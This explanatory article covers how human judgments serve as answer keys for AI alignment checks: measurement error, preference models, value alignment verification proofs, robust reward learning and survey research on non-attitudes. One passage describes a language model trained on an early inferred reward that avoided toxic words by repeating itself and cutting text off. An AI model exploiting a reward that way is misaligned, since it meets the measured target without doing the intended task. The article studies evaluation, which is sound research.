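# Eliciting reliable human judgments as ground truth for alignment checks

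## What an alignment check asks of human judges

An alignment check evaluates an AI agent by comparing what it does or prefers with what people judge to be right. The human judgments serve as the answer key. Collecting them means asking people questions, and psychologists and experimental economists have spent more than half a century studying how much people's answers depend on how the questions are asked.

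*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, tested whether users prefer a chat assistant's replies when it draws on facts about them stored from earlier conversations. Participants supplied queries they had put to ChatGPT, along with facts about their own lives. A language model wrote two replies to each query, one with access to nine of those facts and one without. The participant saw the replies side by side and marked which one they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". After filtering, the researchers had 821 judgments from 87 people.

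The researchers then tested several automatic evaluators, programs that predict which reply a person will like, on pairs where a participant had marked a clear preference. They counted how often each evaluator picked the participant's choice. A chat model that gave its own verdict matched the participants 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Off-the-shelf reward models (models trained on other people's choices to score replies) averaged 58.8%. An evaluator that the researchers fitted to other participants in the same study reached 72.8%. The off-the-shelf evaluators also chose the reply with the personal facts much more often than the participants did.

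Every check of this kind involves queries to people, which produce the answer key, and queries to the agent, which produce the behaviour under test. Here the two sets of queries differed slightly. Each participant knew their whole life, while the evaluators had only nine facts about it. The participants also compared two replies, while the reward models scored each reply separately. Differences like these, rather than the agent's values, could explain some of the disagreement.

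The mismatch can get much worse. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use SummEval, a popular collection of human ratings of machine-written summaries. The original raters saw five summaries together and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies had language models score one summary at a time, or compare two, on scales from 1–3 to 1–100, and one study gave the model a definition of fluency that mentioned disfluency, a speech disorder. All of these studies compared the model's answers with the same human ratings. A formal test of value alignment can still produce a verdict from the two sets of answers, but it cannot correct for the humans and models having been asked different questions.

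### Preferences and right answers

A judge who is asked whether code works can get the answer wrong, whereas one who is asked which reply they would rather receive is reporting a preference. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) bases its advice on this difference. It recommends measuring objective features directly or having one careful person label them, and using several raters for subjective features, such as harmfulness or tone, because raters will disagree.

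A lot of questions that look objective turn out to be partly subjective, and code is the best-documented case. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems with automated tests that decide whether a fix is correct. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the projects concerned reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of those. After allowing for this, roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The setting was a little artificial, since the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks and the agents could not respond to feedback. Still, whether a fix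 passes the tests is clearly a different question from whether a maintainer would merge it, and the second involves a good deal of personal judgment.

The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. An automated answer key still depends on the judgment of the people who wrote the tests.

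Questions about rules fall somewhere in between. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators labelled conversations between customers and AI service agents, recording separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly and whether it had followed company policy. Two people reading the same document found it comparatively hard to agree about policy.

For code, "ground truth" means a fact about what the program does. Human answers are evidence of that fact, and better evidence can overrule them. The meaning is less obvious for preferences. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic uses an old joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three possibilities. If people are like the first umpire, who calls pitches as he sees them, their preferences exist, as body temperature does, and they report them with some bias. If they are like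 the second, who calls pitches as they are, they simply know what they prefer. If they are like the third, who says pitches are nothing until he calls them, they often construct a preference while answering. Slovic thinks decades of experiments favour the third view. If he is right, the ground truth for a preference query can only be the answer people give under a stated procedure, and whoever designs the procedure influences that answer.

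Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested a more demanding standard in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019): the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their own biases. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. Nobody can observe it, and Irving and Askell were unsure whether the concept is well defined for real people, but it still explains how a sincere answer about values could be mistaken.

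### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark of video-generating models, one annotator judged the same 750 pairs of videos twice and gave the same answer on 673 of them, or 89.7%. *Validity* is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to. If a designer wants to know which of two replies is more truthful, but raters pick the more fluent one, their answers are not valid for that purpose, however consistent.

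Chehbouni and colleagues explain that each property has its own kind of error. *Random error* scatters answers and averages out over repetitions. For example, a tired rater may misread a reply today and read it properly tomorrow. *Systematic error* pushes answers in a constant direction, so repetition does not remove it. A rater who tends to favour the reply on the left will still do so after judging many pairs.

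Answers must be reliable to be very valid, but they can be reliable and still entirely wrong. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that researchers tend to forget this, partly because reliability is much easier to measure. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluators of long AI-written research reports, three annotators with doctorates ranked the reports independently and agreed 63% of the time. After discussion, they agreed about 85% of the time. They may have caught each other's oversights, or two of them may have given way to the most confident one, and the rise in agreement is compatible with either explanation.

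*Procedure invariance* is the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same order of preference. Someone who picks reply A over reply B should also rate A higher when scoring the two separately. Most alignment checks rely on this assumption, but it is often false. For example, people will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down.

A payment rule is *incentive compatible* if a truthful answer is the respondent's best answer. For questions about beliefs, the formal definition in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) requires that people strictly prefer the consequences of reporting their actual belief, whatever it is, to those of reporting any other. Plausible rules can fail this requirement badly. In an example from *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), a researcher pays people for answering a question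 correctly, and again for accurately stating how likely their answer is to be right. Someone who is unsure of the right answer but certain that one option is wrong may earn more by choosing that option and reporting, with great confidence, that it is wrong.

### Why close pairs give unstable answers

People sometimes change their answers even when nothing about them has changed. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a utility *u*, a number for how much the person values it, and makes the choice between A and B a matter of chance:

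P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

One way to derive the formula is to assume that each time a person looks at the options, fresh random noise shifts the utility of each, and the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent and have a Gumbel distribution. Only the difference between the utilities matters, so adding 5 to both does not change the choice probabilities. Utility is measured relative to the size of the noise, so the same difference in liking counts as a larger gap for a careful judge than for a distracted one, whose choices are noisier.

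Suppose the gap uA − uB is 1. Then exp(−1) is 0.368, and 1/1.368 is 0.731, so the person chooses A 73% of the time. With a gap of 0.1, exp(−0.1) is 0.905, and 1/1.905 is 0.525, so the person chooses A only 52.5% of the time, even though they still prefer it.

If a person picks A over B with probability P, and is asked the same question twice without remembering their first answer, their two answers differ with probability 2P(1 − P), since they can pick A and then B, or B and then A. The average of this probability over the items in a test is the *retest disagreement*, the share of items on which a person answers differently when asked again.

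| Utility gap | Chance of choosing A | Expected retest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 47.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 21.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 9.0% |

These numbers are large for someone whose utilities stay fixed. Even at a gap of 1, which seems like a definite preference, nearly four in ten answers change when the question is repeated.

Real answers roughly fit the model. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They did not pick the same reply on 24 of them (32%). This happened on 12 of the 29 pairs (41%) where they had first called a reply "slightly" better, and on 12 of the 46 (26%) where they had called it "much" better. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance.

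*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) concludes that an agent's disagreement with the answer key reveals very little about the agent on a close pair, where the model predicts that judges will flip and a flip is ordinary noise. Disagreement on a lopsided pair is much more informative. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal, and researchers have made opposite choices. The memory study tested its evaluators only on pairs where the participant had said "much better". *DeepResearch RewardBench* kept its test difficult by removing every pair of reports whose scores differed by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Both choices are defensible, but 70% agreement would be mediocre on the first set and might be very good on the second.

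*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two known failures of the model. First, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, typically because a different feature stands out in each comparison, and no set of utilities can reproduce such a cycle. Second, people differ from one another. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the pooled answers split evenly and the model estimates a gap of zero, just as it would if every rater were indifferent. Pairwise comparisons are not enough to recover the hidden groups.

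Another limit, which matters more for alignment, is that the formula describes only random error. If every rater overvalues confident prose, the confident reply gets a higher *u*, and no amount of extra data will reveal the bias.

### Where the concern came from

This worry about constant, shared mistakes brought the subject into AI safety. Irving and Askell started from a plan to teach an AI system human values by asking people a very large number of questions. They wrote that if people answered reliably and accurately, the only uncertainties left would be about machine learning. But they did not expect such answers, because people answer quickly and with bias, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more thought than anyone can give them. The right answer can also depend on the community, so asking how much a person *should* return in a trust game measures something different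 from asking how much most people *do* return.

They therefore called for social scientists to run experiments using only people, some of whom play the part of the AI. Their own proposal was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. They argued that researchers should first test judges on questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. Their own informal trial shows why. Two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, one of them lying on purpose, and the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not notice.

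The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has since turned the concern into a research problem for outsiders to work on. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists ways in which judges could introduce systematic error into a training signal, including limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. It treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which people with limited knowledge and their own interests still produce a good collective result, and suggests possible remedies. It assumes that the AI knows more about the task than its judges do, and that each output has a quality which someone could in theory know. The second assumption fits code fairly well, but it fits much less well when the question is which reply a person would rather receive.

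UK AISI's alignment team has also proposed a way to work with errors that nobody can locate. Researchers would assume that judges are wrong on some small, unknown fraction of queries, check whether errors on a well-chosen fraction of that size could reverse the result, and report uncertainty if so. A reader of the team's research agenda questioned the category of systematic error, asking, "if you make your model detailed enough, what error isn't systematic?" The objection has some merit, since a lean towards the left-hand reply is systematic if the same agent's replies always appear on the left, but becomes random error once someone shuffles the sides.

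## Turning human answers into a test of an agent

In *Value Alignment Verification* (2021), Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Anca Dragan and Scott Niekum look for a short list of questions that a person can ask an agent to find out whether it shares that person's values. They prove that such a test works for one idealised kind of agent. Their construction also shows how much damage a single wrong human answer can do.

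### What the test has to guarantee

The agent moves through an environment from one state to the next and collects a reward in each. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect from a given state onwards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The person has a reward function too, and the definition of alignment uses only the person's. An agent with policy π is *ε-value aligned* if

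V*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε for every state s

V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy from state s, and Vπ(s) is the value of the agent's policy, both measured by the person's rewards. If ε = 0, the agent has to behave perfectly by the person's standards, while a larger ε lets it lose a little value. Only behaviour counts, so an agent with strange motives would still be aligned if it always did the right thing.

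A test is a set of queries to the agent, with a rule for passing. Brown and colleagues want the smallest set that keeps two error rates below limits the designer chooses. The false positive rate is the chance that a misaligned agent passes, and the false negative rate is the chance that an aligned agent fails. The limits can differ, since someone testing a self-driving car, for example, would presumably accept a high false negative rate to keep the false positive rate low.

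### How a preference becomes a half-space

Checking the agent's behaviour in every state is hopeless in most environments. Brown and colleagues get around this by assuming that rewards are *linear in features*. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as a car's speed, and the reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight. If Φ is the list of feature totals along a trajectory (a path through the environment) and w is the list of weights, the trajectory's value is

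w · Φ = w1Φ1 + w2Φ2 + …

If someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, their weights must satisfy w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0, and the test checks whether the agent's weights do too. The weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary through the space of all possible weights, in a region called a *half-space*. Each further preference adds another boundary, and the agent passes if its weights lie on the right side of all of them. Multiplying every weight by ten changes no preference, so only the direction of the weights matters. The same construction is still used to fit rewards to preferences. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats the possible weights as points on a sphere, and each answer rules out part of the sphere.

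If the person can write down their reward function, a computer can produce the whole answer key. It works out the best actions in every state and writes an inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one. Most of these inequalities are redundant, because any agent that satisfies the others satisfies them too. Linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, removes the redundant ones, and the remaining inequalities form the test. An examiner who cannot read the agent's weights can ask it to choose between trajectories instead, and each choice shows which side of a boundary its weights are on. For agents that the examiner can only watch, Brown and colleagues offer heuristics, such as placing the agent in states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

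Their island example shows how short a test can be. The environment is a grid of white land, blue water and a green goal. The person's reward is 50 for a green cell, −1 for a white one and −50 for a blue one, so the agent should reach the goal quickly and avoid the water. Two preference queries are enough to test the agent on the whole grid. One checks whether the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking on white cells, and the other checks whether it would rather walk on white cells than enter the water.

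Some invented paths show the arithmetic, leaving aside the discount on later rewards. In the first query, path A crosses two white cells and reaches the goal, while path B wanders over five white cells and never arrives. Counting cells in the order green, white, blue, the difference between A and B is (1, −3, 0), which is worth 50 + 3 = 53 to the person. In the second query, both paths reach the goal, but A walks round the water at a cost of three extra white cells and B goes through one blue cell. The difference is (0, 3, −1), worth −3 + 50 = 47. The agent's weights therefore have to satisfy two inequalities:

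w_green − 3 w_white > 0

3 w_white − w_blue > 0

An agent with weights (100, −1, −200) passes, although its weights are quite different from the person's. One with weights (50, −1, −2) satisfies the first inequality but fails the second (−3 + 2 = −1), so it would swim to save three steps.

Brown and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments.

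### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it has a single reward function and always acts optimally for it. It also assumes that the agent and the person share the same features and differ at most in the weights. Suppose an agent on the island also has a large weight on red cells, and the test grid contains none. It could pass both queries and then, on another island, ignore the goal and head for the nearest red cell. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that two hypotheses about an agent's values can predict identical behaviour throughout an evaluation and different behaviour outside it. Brown and colleagues can rule this out only because they assume they know every feature that matters.

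Language models probably don't have a single reward function. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models compare every pair among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. One set of items came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The models' inconsistencies persisted when the researchers held wording and order fixed, and random noise around one ranking could not explain them.

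A mixture of several rankings often predicted the answers better than a single ranking. On the Moral Machine items, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B but 3.9 for GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS 20B therefore has no single *w* for a test to locate. It could pass a short test once and fail it the next time, depending on which ranking produced each answer.

Even when one ranking fits a model's choices, it may not govern the model's other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. This is in some tension with the previous result, but the outcomes, models and tests were different, and a ranking can predict most choices while its errors still follow a pattern.

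Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model's entry won. Language-model judges compared pairs of entries without being told what was at stake. They preferred the entry written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models probably weren't already doing their best, because telling them outright to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They probably weren't ignoring the sponsor either, because promising to fund something harmful made their entries worse. A rational agent in the sense of the proof would have worked harder for outcomes it ranked highly.

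Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) report more positive evidence in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They had 20 models perform the tasks the models chose, and found stable preferences that were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result, since a model can choose consistently between tasks without putting more effort into the ones it prefers.

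An agent can also share a person's values and still plan badly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models playing games with a partner, and separates the utility an agent assigns to outcomes from the agent's estimate of what each action will lead to. Without that separation, a test that infers values from actions will count a planning mistake as a difference in values.

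### When the person cannot state a reward function

Very few people could write down a reward function for driving. Brown and colleagues therefore also consider people with implicit values, who can pick the better of two trajectories but cannot state the weights behind their choice. The person compares pairs of trajectories, each answer defines a half-space, and the agent must fall on the same side. The geometry is unchanged, but the test now relies on raw human answers, with no written reward function to check them against for mistakes.

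This was tested in a driving simulator, with a program in place of the human. The program answered every query from a fixed reward function and never contradicted itself. Using its answers as the correct ones, the tests classified agents as aligned or misaligned with up to 100% accuracy, and one test reached 100% with only six questions. In a pilot with real human labels, accuracy was 72%.

Some of that drop probably comes from random error, since people answer close pairs inconsistently and the program did not. But people may also care about something outside the chosen features, such as how jerky a ride looks, in which case no set of weights will reproduce their answers. Or they may form their preferences while watching, as Slovic would expect, and judge later pairs by a different standard from earlier ones. The pilot's accuracy figure does not distinguish between these explanations. To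 do that, a designer would have to repeat some questions to measure how often people contradict themselves, then check whether weights fitted to half of a person's answers predict the other half. If someone answers repeated questions consistently but the fitted weights still predict their answers badly, the problem is probably the features or the linear form.

The 72% accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the agents were misaligned. If 70% were, a test that failed every agent would be 70% accurate. The figure also doesn't distinguish between passing misaligned agents, which is dangerous, and failing aligned ones, which is needless. Scoring any test also requires knowing which agents are actually aligned. The simulated human's reward function determines this exactly, but for a real person the standard normally has to come from more answers of the same uncertain kind.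 The pilot gives good reason to doubt that the simulated results carry over to people, but it is a poor guide to how well a careful test would do.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* independently rebuilt the method from scratch for grid environments and added rewards that are not linear in the features and a larger set of actions. According to *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, accuracy stayed high and both error rates stayed low with a minimal number of questions. This is good evidence for the algorithms, but it doesn't settle whether people can supply the answers the algorithms need.

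### What one wrong answer does

Suppose a person's true weights on two features are (3, 1), and option A's features minus option B's are (1, −2). A is better by 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. The correct answer, that A is better, gives the constraint w1 − 2w2 > 0, and an agent with the person's exact weights satisfies it.

Now suppose the person answers B by mistake. Under the logistic choice model, this would happen 27% of the time if the weights are measured on the scale of the person's noise. The inequality reverses to 2w2 − w1 > 0. An agent with weights (3, 1), identical to the person's, now scores 2 − 3 = −1 and fails. An agent with weights (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1 and satisfies the constraint, even though it would choose the option that is worse for the person.

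Asking more questions does not undo the effect of a false answer, because the agent has to satisfy every constraint. Later answers can shrink the region of passing weights but cannot restore a point that an earlier answer removed. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for learning a reward function from human preferences: if each answer eliminates every candidate that conflicts with it, one false answer permanently eliminates the true reward.

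The remedy is to assume that at most a certain share of the answers in each batch is false, and to keep every candidate reward that satisfies the rest. With three answers and an assumed maximum of one third, a candidate is kept if it satisfies any two. The true reward is kept as long as no batch has a larger share of false answers than assumed.

Xie and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, with a program standing in for the human and some of its answers flipped at random. On a task where the robot swings up a pole on a cart, using the true reward function gave a score of 149. With 30% of answers flipped, their method scored 111 and a standard one scored 43. When no answers were flipped and their method made no allowance for false ones, it scored 138, about the same as the standard method's 143. In another task with 20% of answers flipped, assuming 30% did little harm, but assuming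 none made the results much worse. The proof covers any pattern of errors within the assumed share, but the experiments covered only random flips, which are probably easier to handle than the mistakes of a real person who repeatedly misjudges the same trade-off.

Applying this remedy to a test of an agent would mean letting the agent miss a question or two, which conflicts with keeping the test short. Brown and colleagues remove every redundant question, so each remaining one checks something the others do not. In the island example, an agent that is allowed to miss one of the two questions can pass even though it prefers to swim. A test that allows errors needs several questions about each trade-off, so it loses much of the brevity that made the method attractive.

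### Dropping close pairs

The other defence is to leave out the questions that people are most likely to get wrong. If the designer only needs ε-value alignment, small losses are acceptable, so the test can drop any pair whose options differ by less than ε in value to the person. Here is how a threshold of 1.5 would affect four possible queries for the person with weights (3, 1):

| Feature difference, A minus B | Value of the difference to the person | What the agent's ratio w1/w2 must be | Kept at ε = 1.5? |
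|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 1 | above 2 | no |
| (−1, 4) | 1 | below 4 | no |
| (1, −1) | 2 | above 1 | yes |
| (−1, 6) | 3 | below 6 | yes |

The person's own ratio is 3. With all four queries and correct answers, an agent passes if its ratio is between 2 and 4. After the filter, it passes if its ratio is between 1 and 6. The unreliable answer to the first query can no longer make a perfect agent fail, but the test is much more lenient.

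The leniency can allow losses greater than ε. An agent with weights (1.5, 1) passes the filtered test even though it chooses B in the first query, where the person loses only 1. If the same trade-off appears on a larger scale, with a feature difference of (10, −20), the agent still chooses B and the person loses 10. Small losses can also add up over many decisions.

The designer can look for a larger version of a close pair instead of dropping it. For example, (10, −20) defines the same half-space as (1, −2), so the question tests the same boundary, but the gap is 10 and a random slip becomes very unlikely. This partial solution works for cells on a grid or minutes of travel time. It is much harder for two chat replies, where nobody knows how to make one exactly ten times as tactful, and people may not value large amounts in proportion to small ones.

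The threshold ε means nothing until the designer fixes a scale for the weights, because multiplying all weights by ten leaves every preference unchanged but makes every gap ten times larger. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) avoids this problem in its analysis of Moral Machine data. It fits weights on 24 features to each country's answers, and counts a country as having a strong opinion on a dilemma only if the gap is larger than a chosen share (25%, 50% or 75%) of that country's gaps. This rule works the same way on any scale, but it discards a fixed proportion of questions even if a respondent has clear views on all of them.

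With a real person, the gaps have to be estimated from their answers, so any systematic errors in the answers carry over into the estimates. If someone always overrates fast driving, the fitted weights will give a large gap in favour of the faster car, and the filter will keep the questions that the bias has corrupted.

### Testing language models against people's values

Since 2025, work on language models has mostly replaced proofs of alignment with estimates or averages that no single answer can overturn. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the original method. It keeps the linear reward over shared features but replaces the hard boundaries with the logistic model, so an answer makes some weights less probable instead of ruling them out. The result is a probability distribution over weights, which shows how much the answers leave undecided.

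They took a model trained to avoid toxic text, paired its outputs with those of the original model, and inferred weights in five rounds, each adding new pairs. To check the inferred reward, they used it to train a fresh copy of the original model. After one round, the new model avoided toxic words partly by repeating itself and breaking off mid-text. After later rounds, it wrote fluently and was about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. But the true reward was the output of a toxicity classifier, which stood in for human annotators. Like the driving experiments with a simulated human, this experiment shows that the method can recover a standard that exists in explicit form.

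Other researchers use people's answers but measure distance instead of setting a pass mark. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave each model up to 10,000 driving dilemmas that varied nine factors, such as age, sex and species. It calculated how much each factor changed the model's choices, then measured the distance between those nine numbers and the corresponding numbers for people. Unlike a half-space, distance does not distinguish exaggerating a preference from reversing it. If a factor shifts people's choices by 0.2, a model with a shift of 0.5, which exaggerates the preference, is as far away as a model with a shift of −0.1, which reverses it.

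*Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) asked 75 models and 376 Americans to rate the importance of the same 12 qualities of AI systems from 0 to 10. The models answered "as an AI model" and the people "as an AI user", and this small change in wording might explain some of the differences between their ratings. A model can also rate a quality as important without showing that quality in its behavior.

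For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience. The comparison tests the Spec as interpreted by a model, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. That influence could have raised the agreement rate.

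Participants also judged each set of replies in isolation, so someone might rank a permissive answer to an erotic request first without considering what the same policy would mean for children. In Brown and colleagues' terms, a comparison constrains only the features on which the options differ. The replies on the screen did not differ in their effect on other users, because that effect was not shown.

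## Finding out whether a person has a stable judgment

Designers who use a person's answer as ground truth usually assume that the person held a judgment and reported it, perhaps with some random error. Survey researchers began to doubt this assumption in the 1960s, after asking the same Americans the same political questions several times.

### People who answer without an opinion

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied interviews from 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Party loyalty was much more stable than views on policy. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas like housing, a subject that Converse thought most people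 had never considered before and would never consider again outside an interview.

National opinion had barely changed, so Converse doubted that many people had really changed their minds. He suggested that some people held a fixed opinion and the rest picked a side at random. Survey researchers call these random answers *non-attitudes*. If a share *s* of people have fixed opinions and the others repeat their answer half the time, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65, and *s* is 30%.

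Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, rejected this conclusion, arguing that answers can vary even when people have real attitudes. Others blamed the questions. The arithmetic is also consistent with their view, because if each person leans toward one side and picks it 77% of the time, two answers from the same person also agree about 65% of the time.

A third interview does not help distinguish the two explanations if one looks only at which side people took. Three answers to a two-sided question either all match or split two to one. If each pair of interviews agrees 65% of the time, exactly 47.5% of people must give the same answer all three times, whatever produced the answers. With four interviews, Converse's explanation predicts that 39% never switch and the rival one predicts 36%, a very small difference to look for in survey data. Converse used rank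 correlations, which contain more information than sides alone, but repeating a question can still show that an answer is unstable without showing why.

There is more direct evidence that people hide a lack of opinion. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reviews experiments in which offering a "don't know" option typically raised its use by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood on a liberal–conservative scale when the interviewer did not mention "don't know" as an option, and 22.4% said so when the interviewer did. In another survey, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it.

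Slovic's *constructed preferences* differ from non-attitudes because they draw on considerations that people really hold. A person who is asked whether a chatbot should joke about a politician might think of free speech one day and fairness the next. The boundary between constructed preferences and non-attitudes is blurry, and Smith argues that there is a continuum, with no obvious place for a sincere opinion formed on the spot. Answers to many questions about AI conduct probably fall in the middle, because most people have never had to think about those questions.

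### Four kinds of answer and four tests

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings or choices. They argue that developers should find out whether the answers are preferences at all before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of answer, with examples from existing data:

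- A **non-attitude** reflects no preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers recommend excluding such answers or giving them less weight.
- A **constructed preference** depends on what stands out at the time. Someone rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. The remedy is a better question and a cautious reading of the answers.
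- A **measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the task or from careless reading. A chatbot merely repeated a user's message, and the user rated this at 47 and at 1. Here the designer should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. Someone rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement at 63 and at 85. These are the answers to use.

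To tell them apart, the researchers propose four tests of consistency:

| Test | What the designer does | What inconsistent answers suggest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same query again later | A non-attitude | Real indifference looks the same, and people may remember their first answer |
| Rewording | Asks an equivalent query in other words | A constructed preference | The two wordings may differ in substance |
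| Order | Swaps the order of the options | Careless answering, or anchoring on the first option | A person can pass without having any settled view of the content |
| Related items | Compares answers to several queries about one value | No coherent position, or an unsettled one | The person may have good reasons to treat the cases differently |

For yes-or-no queries, the score is the share of pairs on which the two answers match, and a score near 50% on repeated queries suggests guessing. For a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as matching if they are within about 15 points of each other.

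None of the four tests detects a stable difference in how raters interpret a question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every test while answering different questions. Detecting the difference requires interviews or a statistical check of whether particular items work differently in different groups. Asking people to justify their answers is less useful than it sounds, because people often defend choices they never made, a phenomenon known as choice blindness.

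### How much inconsistency the data contain

Ghafouri and colleagues tried these ideas on two collections of ratings. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

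Neither collection was built for testing consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM (1 means identical) and 0.7 in PluriHarms, which contains no repeated prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

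Both figures are hard to interpret. In PRISM, people rated replies, and up to four models answered each opening prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, so in the other 71 the person may simply have liked one reply better than another. The rate also depends heavily on how one selects the pairs. In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 similar pairs were inconsistent.

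The PluriHarms figure has a worse problem, because many of the "inconsistencies" it counts appear to match the researchers' own judgments. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. For four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. One prompt, for example, asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and its partner asked the same about 14- to 16-year-olds. The detailed results imply that about 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" came from people who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Lowering the similarity threshold to 0.6 gives 3,000 observations and a similar rate of 37%, but people also have more reason to rate less similar prompts differently.

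#### Identical replies

The clearest PRISM evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone gave ratings at least 15 points apart to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

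These are shares of the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to classify the cases, considering, among other things, the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the four value-laden cases. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but they had used the type of content to assign them.

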